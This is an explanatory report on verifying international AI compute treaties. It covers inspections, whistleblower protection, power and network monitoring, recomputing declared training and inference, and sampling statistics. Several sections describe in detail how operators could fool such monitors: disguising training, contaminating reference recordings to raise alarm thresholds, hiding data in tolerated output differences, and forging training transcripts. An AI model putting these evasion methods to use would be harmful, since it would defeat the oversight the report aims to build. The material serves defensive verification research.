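The IAEA's inspections originally focused on declared facilities, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite them. Governments then gave inspectors much more power to look for undeclared sites, but the IAEA still often learns of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centers would have the same weakness as the original inspections.

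The war in Ukraine ended inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but each found it harder to confirm that the other was doing so. Inspections of American and Chinese data centers could end just as abruptly in a crisis over Taiwan.

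Rivals can also test verification methods together before they have to rely on them. A 1974 treaty that capped the size of underground nuclear tests had still not taken effect by 1988, partly because the US and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment that year, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans favored burying a cable near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which indicated the size of the explosion. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. An AI version could begin with one data center in each country, where visiting inspectors would try to find chips that the host had deliberately not declared.

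Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones. The US and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones. This is a good reason to start small with AI, but progress may be slow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, the compute used to train frontier models would increase more than a billionfold in that time.

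### Can nuclear methods work for AI?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools. For each, Krawec looks for an AI equivalent and asks how hard it would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want to adopt it, and how soon it could be ready.

Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and leaks as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own database collects new material twice a day, and analysts then check each item. Voluntary reporting by AI companies gets a medium rating, since they already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. A compulsory list of all the hardware in a data center gets a low rating, because no international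 body has the power to demand one. These ratings reflect how easily each tool could be adopted, not how much it would reveal, and inspectors need the hardware list far more than they need another database of public information.

Inspectors could count chips much as they count warheads, but a chip shows no visible trace of its past work. An IAEA inspector can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and find particles of highly enriched uranium long after it was made. An H100 used for a forbidden training run last week looks the same as one used to run a customer chatbot.

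Arms inspectors have agreed standards for their measurements. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Nuclear inspections are therefore a much more useful precedent for verifying a limit on chips than for verifying a promise that a model is safe.

Most data centers are commercial, unlike missile bases, but treaty inspections can cover commercial sites too. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit private factories, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. But a cloud company also holds its customers' data, and those customers might object to an inspection even if the company did not.

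An AI inspectorate might struggle to hire enough experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect inspection rules to need constant revision as AI changes, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules from 1997 still largely work.

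### Checking a fact without seeing the secrets

Fear of exposing secrets can prevent an inspection system from starting. The US rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Managed access can reduce this fear. The host and the inspectors agree on a narrow fact to check, and the host may hide everything else.

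The US and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missile plants from the outside under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, to make sure that no banned SS-20 missiles left it. They could weigh large vehicles at the gate and x-ray some of them, but the treaty didn't let them inside the factory. Inspectors from Moscow did the same at a plant in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits what inspectors can see during challenge inspections. A host may cover sensitive equipment, put away documents and log off computers, and inspectors may choose at random which rooms to enter.

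At a data center, an operator could turn off the screens and cover any equipment that would reveal military work. Inspectors could then choose racks at random, read the serial numbers and follow the cables. They would learn how many chips the site had and how the chips were connected, without seeing model weights or customer data. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let governments rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites and limit foreign inspectors' access.

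This largely answers the secrecy objection to counting chips. A data center's location may be sensitive, but Baker notes that the US and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Some risk remains whenever foreign experts enter a building, especially since the people best able to spot a violation are also the most likely to learn something useful from what they see.

Managed access is much less help in finding out what the chips are doing. A chemical plant can protect its secrets by logging off its computers, but inspectors at a data center need to check the computers themselves. To confirm that they run only permitted work, someone has to examine code or data, or use equipment that can do so without revealing them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the skeptics' view that countries would refuse any system that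 might leak their secrets, and that the technology to prevent leaks is not yet robust. Baker is more hopeful, but agrees that the technology needs further research.

Until that technology exists, governments could allow more intrusive inspections or accept weaker evidence. If the evidence is too weak, the draft treaty's fallback is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without learning anything about the model it used to run.

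### What insiders know

Some violations are too small for inspections to find. Scher cites research which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Inspectors are unlikely to find eight chips in a spare room, but the researchers using them know they are there.

Insiders can also reveal intentions and lies. An engineer may know that a company falsified a safety test, or that a program it declared as weather research was training a model. A secret data center needs builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants, any of whom might notice that something is wrong even if they don't understand AI.

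Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to the first Gemini models. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%, compared with 26% if 30 people knew. The real chances would probably be lower, because a government that planned to cheat would choose people it trusted and watch them closely.

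Interviews can help even when nobody intends to reveal anything, because inspectors can ask several employees about the same project and look for contradictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. To protect trade secrets, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting questions to a narrow scope that both sides agree on beforehand. An embedded evaluator who works at a company every day might learn more, but would also have more chances to see its secrets.

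A well-prepared group could still lie consistently. Scher suggests research into lie detectors, as even an unreliable result could show inspectors where to look next. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. That seems wiser, since a government could use them to find whistleblowers.

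Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best sources on covert projects. Financial regulators have shown that rewards can work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of its customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Rewards could encourage false accusations, so a verifier should pay only after confirming the information independently.

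### When employees are afraid to talk

An employee who reports a violation may lose their job and be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make such agreements unenforceable against people who report violations, and would forbid companies and governments from retaliating. These protections would help most in countries with independent courts. An employee who fears the state has more to lose, and the state's promise of protection may be worthless if the state ordered the violation.

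Ordinary secure messaging may not help a whistleblower whose computer and apartment are under surveillance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes regular private meetings in a building that the verifier controls. The operator would have to send many of its relevant employees, all for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Meeting with the entire staff of a company like the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, would be impractical, but the meetings could cover the people most likely to know about a violation.

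Some employees may not realize they have anything to report, because the operator has told each of them only a small part of the plan. The verifier could let an employee read the part of the operator's declaration that describes their work and ask whether it is accurate. The employee would read it on a computer, with representatives of both sides present but unable to see the screen. This would keep the declaration secret from the verifier and make it harder for the operator to intimidate the employee.

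Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. But few researchers would accuse their government of cheating while one of its officials was in the room. Private meetings are safer for the researcher, and the two sides can still agree in advance on which questions the inspectors may ask.

Whistleblowers may also need to leave their country, so the draft treaty would require governments to offer them and their families asylum and safe passage. Since 1949, US law has similarly allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. Governments may resist paying whistleblowers rewards, which Scher and colleagues admit could look like paying citizens to defect. National leaders could make reporting feel less like treason by announcing that a secret AI project is a serious offense even if a superior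 orders it. Scher compares this to a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

All these measures depend on people being involved, but AI is taking over more of the work of AI research. A future secret project might need only a few loyal officials and some technicians who don't know what the chips are for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An operator could train that behavior out, but would need people to do it, and one of them might disclose the project.

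## Measuring what the chips are doing from outside

A verifier can get evidence of a forbidden training run, even if no employee reports it, by measuring the electricity the chips use and the data sent out of the building. All computing uses electricity, and a secretly trained model is of little use to its owner unless the model or its outputs can leave the building. The verifier can take both measurements with its own meters and network equipment, without trusting the operator's software.

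### Why training and inference look different

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, in which the chip calculates how each weight contributed to the errors. The optimizer then adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

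Chips that train a model together all compute, exchange their results and start the next step, in a cycle that takes about a second. Power falls by about 30% during each exchange, according to published figures used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). A chatbot service has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps adding new ones to those already in progress. Answering a request does have two stages that load the chip differently. Reading the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the answer depends more on the speed of the chip's memory.

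### Recognizing training from examples

One way to use these differences is to train a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories, on many recorded examples of permitted and forbidden work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open-weight models, or did one of 25 other things, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

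The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one in 256 of the sensor's readings, so a verifier could use much slower equipment.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for detecting training reached 98% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. The classifier used nine readings that each chip reports about itself once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. This method requires no extra sensors, but an operator who controls the software could falsify the readings. A verifier could therefore rely on the readings only if the chips had secure reporting. To fool an outside sensor like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used,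 the operator would have to change the work the chips do.

Both classifiers did worse against some disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43% to 87% of it in their hardest tests, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and the new version had no examples of that disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected 48% to 88% of training under the most effective disguise they tried. After they added a rule that checks for the brief dip during the optimizer update, their classifier detected at least 98%.

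Once Rahman and Tajdari gave their classifier examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time, so the verifier's problem is disguises that nobody has thought of yet. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%. Training on several chips at once was much harder to disguise than training on one, and Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, although their largest tests used only eight.

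### Flagging anything undeclared

A verifier can record only permitted work and flag anything that doesn't resemble it, so it doesn't have to anticipate disguises. Scher and Thiergart described this approach in 2024, and Kimpson tested it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). The operator must declare every kind of work the chip will do, so anything else is a reason to investigate.

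Kimpson used one H200 chip and a language model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A sensor on the chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The forbidden work was training, which Kimpson ran both openly and disguised in five ways.

Kimpson fitted the monitoring program to one set of recordings of permitted work, so that it could score any five-second window by how unusual it was. Kimpson then used a separate set of permitted recordings to choose the threshold for flagging a window, setting it so that 95% of the windows in that set scored at or below it. The program examined a new window every second and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five.

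On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among periods of permitted inference. The recordings cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already active at the start of 47 episodes, and Kimpson counted these as detected.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes. It raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, which is too short a test to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. Across thousands of chips, even a much lower rate would give inspectors many false alarms to investigate.

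The results also depend on which recordings of permitted work are used. When Kimpson used only recordings of the chip generating answers, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That makes the monitor useless, though the verifier would notice the problem.

A different mistake caused a failure that the verifier would not notice. Kimpson again fitted the program only to answer generation, but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. The program scored the idle windows as highly unusual, which raised the threshold above the scores for hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have seen the same result if there had been no hidden training.

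An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by training a model while the verifier was recording what was supposed to be permitted work. Because the threshold allows for the most unusual 5% of windows, it rises to the level of training once training makes up about 5% of the recording. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings. It also has to spread them over several days, because a reference Kimpson made from a single run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

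The verifier can test a monitor by running some training itself. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all of this training, while the one with the misplaced threshold flagged only 0.17%. But a faulty monitor can still pass this test. After Kimpson added a little training to the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed all of the best-disguised run. The tests should therefore include training as hard to detect as anything the operator might attempt.

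Kimpson also tried the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. One caught training that ran alongside inference but mislabeled all prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed the best-disguised run. Kimpson's equipment and workloads differed from theirs, so this was a severe test, but a verifier would face similar differences between its laboratory and an operator's data center.

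An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip did ordinary non-AI work missing from the declaration. The monitor therefore suits a data center that does a few well-defined jobs better than a cloud service whose customers can run any program.

Kimpson's results are promising, but they come from one chip and one small model. None of the disguises adapted to the monitor, and the tests left out the kind of disguise that had most weakened the earlier classifiers. Permitted work and hidden training also received close scores, which might overlap if the permitted jobs were more varied. A frontier operator might serve dozens of models, and Kimpson didn't test how many more recordings that would require.

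### Metering a whole data center

Fitting a sensor to each of 100,000 chips would take a lot of work, so Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a single meter on a building's power supply could detect training. Companies don't share measurements of whole data centers, so the researchers simulated a data center in which either a training run or an inference service used 90% of the power that went to AI.

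Their program searches for the once-a-second rhythm of training. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path across the frames that gives the highest score:

path score = (total prominence of the chosen frequencies − total jumps between them) ÷ number of frames

Subtracting the jumps favors a rhythm that drifts slowly, as a real one does when a chip overheats or a connection slows down. Random noise scores badly because its strongest frequency keeps jumping.

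The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training and raised false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), most commercial electricity meters in the United States record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so verifiers would have to install their own.

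Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only making the training steps extremely irregular was very effective, concealing training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still detected 87% of runs that used this method. In small experiments on a real chip, the method also required 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard.

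An operator could also use batteries to smooth its power draw. Data centers have innocent reasons to do this, because swings in power draw can strain the grid. The verifier could respond by putting another meter between the batteries and the chips. Some bulk inference draws power in a regular rhythm, like training, and would cause false alarms. The rhythm also doesn't show how large a training run is, so this method works best where the operator has promised not to train at all.

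Power meters could also help find undeclared chips. Parshall calculates that sixteen H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as about twenty American homes. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly that constant. British Columbia's electric utility looked for secret cannabis farms by comparing the electricity it sent down its lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and reduced power theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm used about as much power as sixteen H100s. Chips that share a meter with a large factory would be much harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit many possible sites.

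### How much work a power meter can miss

Detecting training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses per operation depends partly on the numbers it is multiplying and their format. An operator could therefore run its declared work in a way that uses less energy, do secret work with the energy it saved, and keep its total power use plausible.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the most secret work that this could conceal:

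hidden operations = (uncertainty about the energy used by declared work + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The chip must also have enough spare time to do the hidden operations. The researchers measured energy use on Nvidia A100 chips and expressed the hidden work that could go undetected as a fraction of what a chip could do at full speed on the declared type of work. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's time. Uncertainty about the energy used by that work could conceal 0.90 of a chip's full capacity, and uncertainty about overhead another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The chip could fit this hidden work into the remaining 58% of its time by using faster 8-bit arithmetic instead of the declared 16-bit arithmetic.

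This is an upper limit, and an operator may be unable to exploit every uncertainty at once. But in a test, the researchers concealed 41% of a chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. A verifier that relied on total energy alone could miss a lot of computation.

Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own chips would show how much energy it needs. This would reduce the limit on hidden work from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew how fast the operator's chips had been running, which nobody can yet check reliably. Without that information, the limit would stay at about 1. The lowest figure, 0.059, requires further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chip's overhead. Even that may be too high for a strict treaty, because at that fraction 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work in about 20 days.

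### Recording what enters and leaves

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. A full copy of a data center's traffic could tell verifiers a lot, but it could also expose secrets to spies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes giving the verifier only a digital fingerprint of each group of messages, while the operator keeps the messages themselves. Later, the verifier would choose fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data for a secure facility to check, for instance by repeating the work that produced it. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record.

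Each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment, so the design uses optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fiber and send a copy to each side. The operator could confirm that the verifier was receiving only fingerprints, and the verifier could confirm that the fingerprints matched the traffic, without either having to trust a chip that the other had supplied.

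Operators could still try to smuggle information out through the timing of messages or the technical labels attached to them. The device would therefore release messages on a fixed schedule and replace the adjustable parts of the labels with random numbers that both sides helped generate.

The answers are harder to control. An AI model may give slightly different answers when it repeats the same work, so a check has to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to hide a message. The paper estimates that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could leak this way. At that rate, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has already released software designed to provide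 it.

This kind of tap makes it harder to get a model out of the data center, but only if the tapped cables are the only way out, and it doesn't stop an operator from secretly training one inside. A determined operator might send data out by radio, through the power lines, or by varying the building's heat. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that affordable equipment could limit these other routes to on the order of kilobits per second for each server rack or group of racks. At one kilobit per second, a single rack would take about 250 years to send out a terabyte. But a thousand racks sending different parts of it could finish in about three months, so the verifier would also have to consider the total rate for the whole building.

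Taps on the connections between chips inside a data center could provide more direct evidence of training. The traffic there is so heavy that a verifier would probably have to record random samples. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that these taps would add 0.2% to 1.5% to the upfront cost of a data center. For a one-gigawatt site costing $44 billion, that is roughly $90 million to $660 million. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes network taps the default way to collect evidence, which a separate, isolated facility would evaluate.

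Nobody had built the fingerprinting device when its designers published their proposal in June 2026, though similar equipment already exists in ordinary networks. They expected a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. Specialized hardware should be much faster, but it still has to pass tests by people trying to defeat it.

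### Limiting the connections between chips

The slow links that Scher and Thiergart suggest between groups of 128 chips would restrict traffic rather than record it. If a model has 100 billion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, sending one 200-gigabyte update over a connection of 25 gigabits a second would take 64 seconds. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates at every step, about once a second, so they would spend nearly all their time waiting. By contrast, a group of 128 chips that each generated 2,000 tokens of text a second would need less than half a gigabit a second.

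Unfortunately for the verifier, the groups can exchange updates less often, as scattered sites can. If they did so every 500 steps in this example, the 64-second wait would add only about 13% to the training time.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second joins them. Parshall concludes that this limit allows ordinary commercial use but does little to hinder evaders, except those using very small groups of chips. The draft's limit on memory may be a greater obstacle. Each group has to hold the entire model, so an operator with little memory in each group would have to train a smaller model and use more compute to get the same performance.

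A tighter limit on connections would do more to slow training. At one gigabit a second, the 128 chips could still send their text, but sending each model update would take almost 27 minutes. The operator could compensate by compressing the updates or sending them even less often. Bandwidth limits are therefore better at making forbidden training slow and inefficient than at preventing it.

### The first test systems

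Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all used an H200 hosted by Amodo to take the measurements in their published research.

Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification methods, is building a test site around two servers with eight H100s each. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes how an independent team will try to defeat the equipment. The institute hosting the site will write the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. This arrangement is sensible because Lucid has a commercial interest in success. The first tests will cover three claims, including one about where the computing takes place.

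Lucid also offers other researchers free access to a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results. Researchers can test power meters, network equipment and physical monitoring there, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*. The site has one cabinet so far, and Lucid doesn't guarantee that it will contain any AI chips.

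## Re-running declared work to test the operator's records

A power meter can show that chips are training something, but not which model or on what data. The operator's job register lists those details. The verifier can test whether the register is true by picking some of the recorded jobs, repeating them on a machine that both sides trust, and comparing the results with those on record.

The operator saves everything needed to repeat each job, including the code, inputs, settings and results. As with the traffic records, it gives the verifier only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint hides the record's contents but prevents the operator from later substituting a different record. The verifier chooses which jobs to check only after receiving the fingerprints, because an operator that knew the choices in advance could keep honest records of those jobs alone.

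### Shavit's scheme

Shavit applied this idea to training in 2023. While a chip trains a model, it holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In this design, software built into the chip pauses training, copies those weights to the operator's storage and keeps a fingerprint of the copy. It does this at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, because an operator that knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand. Inspectors would read the fingerprints when they examined the chip.

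Inspectors can't learn anything about a training run from a fingerprint alone, so the operator must also keep a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. For each snapshot, the operator must supply the transcript of the run that produced it. Training with the same settings and data produces nearly the same weights, and a model has so many weights that a false transcript would almost never match the snapshot by accident.

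Repeating an entire run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data and checks whether the result is close to the later checkpoint. If the operator's records pass this test, the verifier can use them to find out how much compute the run took, whether the data included forbidden material, and how the finished model scores on agreed tests.

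Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. If an operator with 100,000 H100s spread a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, the run would occupy about 314 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 770 of the operator's chips. A run of about 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy more chips, so 60 inspections would be enough. By the same formula, enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 7,600 inspections. All these figures are for runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation.

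To police a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP across ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take roughly 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit did not prove that an operator couldn't write a convincing false transcript, so the transcript is the scheme's weak point. The scheme borrows from "proof of learning", a method for settling who owns a model, which researchers had already found ways to fool. A government is also harder to guard against than a model thief, because it knows its model's true history and might be willing to use twice the original compute to disguise that history.

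Shavit suggests some defenses. The operator could commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know what weights the chips will record. It could also be required to start every run from random weights generated by a known program, so that it can't present the second half of a long run as a new, short one. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheating operator wouldn't know which mistakes might expose it.

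### Why two honest runs differ

The trusted machine will rarely get exactly the same result as the operator, even if the operator is honest. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01.

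AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem. The order in which they add numbers depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt through one model 1,000 times. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the model's most likely next token.

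In training, these differences accumulate with every step, so the verifier needs to decide how much difference to accept. One measure compares the disagreement with how far the weights moved during the segment, meaning the stretch of training between two checkpoints:

relative error = distance between the repeated and recorded weights ÷ average distance that the two versions moved

A verifier can repeat some honestly run segments several times to see how large this error normally gets, then set the limit a little higher. If the limit is too low, honest operators will fail the test, but if it is too high, a dishonest operator can alter the work without exceeding it.

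### Proving what a model learned from

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for cheaper ways to expose false transcripts. They found that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. They measure this as follows:

memorization = average error on text kept out of training − error on the passage

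Memorization of the text the model has just trained on should jump in a genuine checkpoint but not in an invented one. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the text. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

A public program uses a fingerprint of the whole training dataset to generate the model's starting weights and shuffle the data. Changing a single character in the dataset completely changes the order, so the operator can't adjust the dataset afterwards to fit a model it has already trained.

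Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and on public models with up to a billion. Memorization was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training. The checks exposed a transcript that joined two different runs and another that contained invented checkpoints. They also detected when a model had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

Extra data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for memorization of text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% programming code to one segment, the memorization test didn't detect it. But the weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still go undetected. This is a minor problem for a limit on total compute but a serious one for a ban on training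 with certain dangerous material.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the operator can't shuffle a complete dataset in advance if the model produces its own training data as it goes. Companies now rely heavily on this kind of training, so the gap is much more serious than it was in 2023.

For the largest models, even 1.3% is a lot of compute. For Grok 4's training run, it would be about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about six months at 40% of full speed.

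### Checking a model's answers

To check inference, the verifier must determine whether the declared model produced a recorded answer. Asking the same question again is unreliable because one rounding difference may change a word and everything after it. DiFR (divergence from reference) instead feeds the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the token it would have chosen at each point. The copy can process the whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating a new one.

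Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but the verifier can reproduce that too. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If both sides use the same seed, they get the same noise, and Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens then matched exactly. For the others, they calculate a gap:

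gap = highest total on the verifier's machine − total there for the operator's token

Rounding usually changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so the gaps in honest runs tend to be small. A different model or seed produces larger gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs it knows to be honest.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights. They could distinguish the proper model from one with heavily compressed weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs). A subtler change, which compressed only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

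The results were worse when the two sides used different hardware. When answers from both A100 and H200 chips counted as honest, the basic method could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the largest model's answers, though it could when the chips and software matched. A different way of combining the gaps also helped, but a verifier would still benefit from owning some of every type of chip the operator uses.

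In another version of DiFR, the operator saves a compressed record of the model's internal calculations along with each answer. This version needs only two tokens to detect heavily compressed weights. However, the record shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it, because an operator could get the text from another model and run it through the declared one afterwards.

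DiFR is already useful to ordinary customers. Anthropic once took weeks to find a bug that kept its models from choosing the most likely words and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A treaty verifier would also face deliberate deception, including messages hidden in the small differences that the check tolerates. To remove that tolerance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes that the operator record the exact software version and which requests the chips processed together. The verifier would then repeat the work on identical chips or simulate those chips in software.

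### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the recorded segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true segment, so:

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether there are a million segments or a billion.

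| Share of segments that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The formula assumes that the operator has committed to its records and can't predict the verifier's choices. It also assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false segments they cover, the 95% in the example falls to 78%.

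False alarms accumulate in the same way. If 1% of honest segments fail their checks, a verifier that checks 300 segments from an honest operator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A failure should therefore lead to a longer, more careful repetition before anyone accuses the operator of cheating.

Segments should also represent equal amounts of chip time, or an operator could hide a huge forbidden run in a single record. Ten thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 0.8% of their chip time for a year. If the operator recorded that time as permitted work, 300 checks spread over the year would have a 91% chance of finding a false segment. With 100,000 H100s, the same run would take 0.08% of the year's chip time, and the chance would fall to 21%. The verifier would then need about 3,800 checks to reach a 95% chance.

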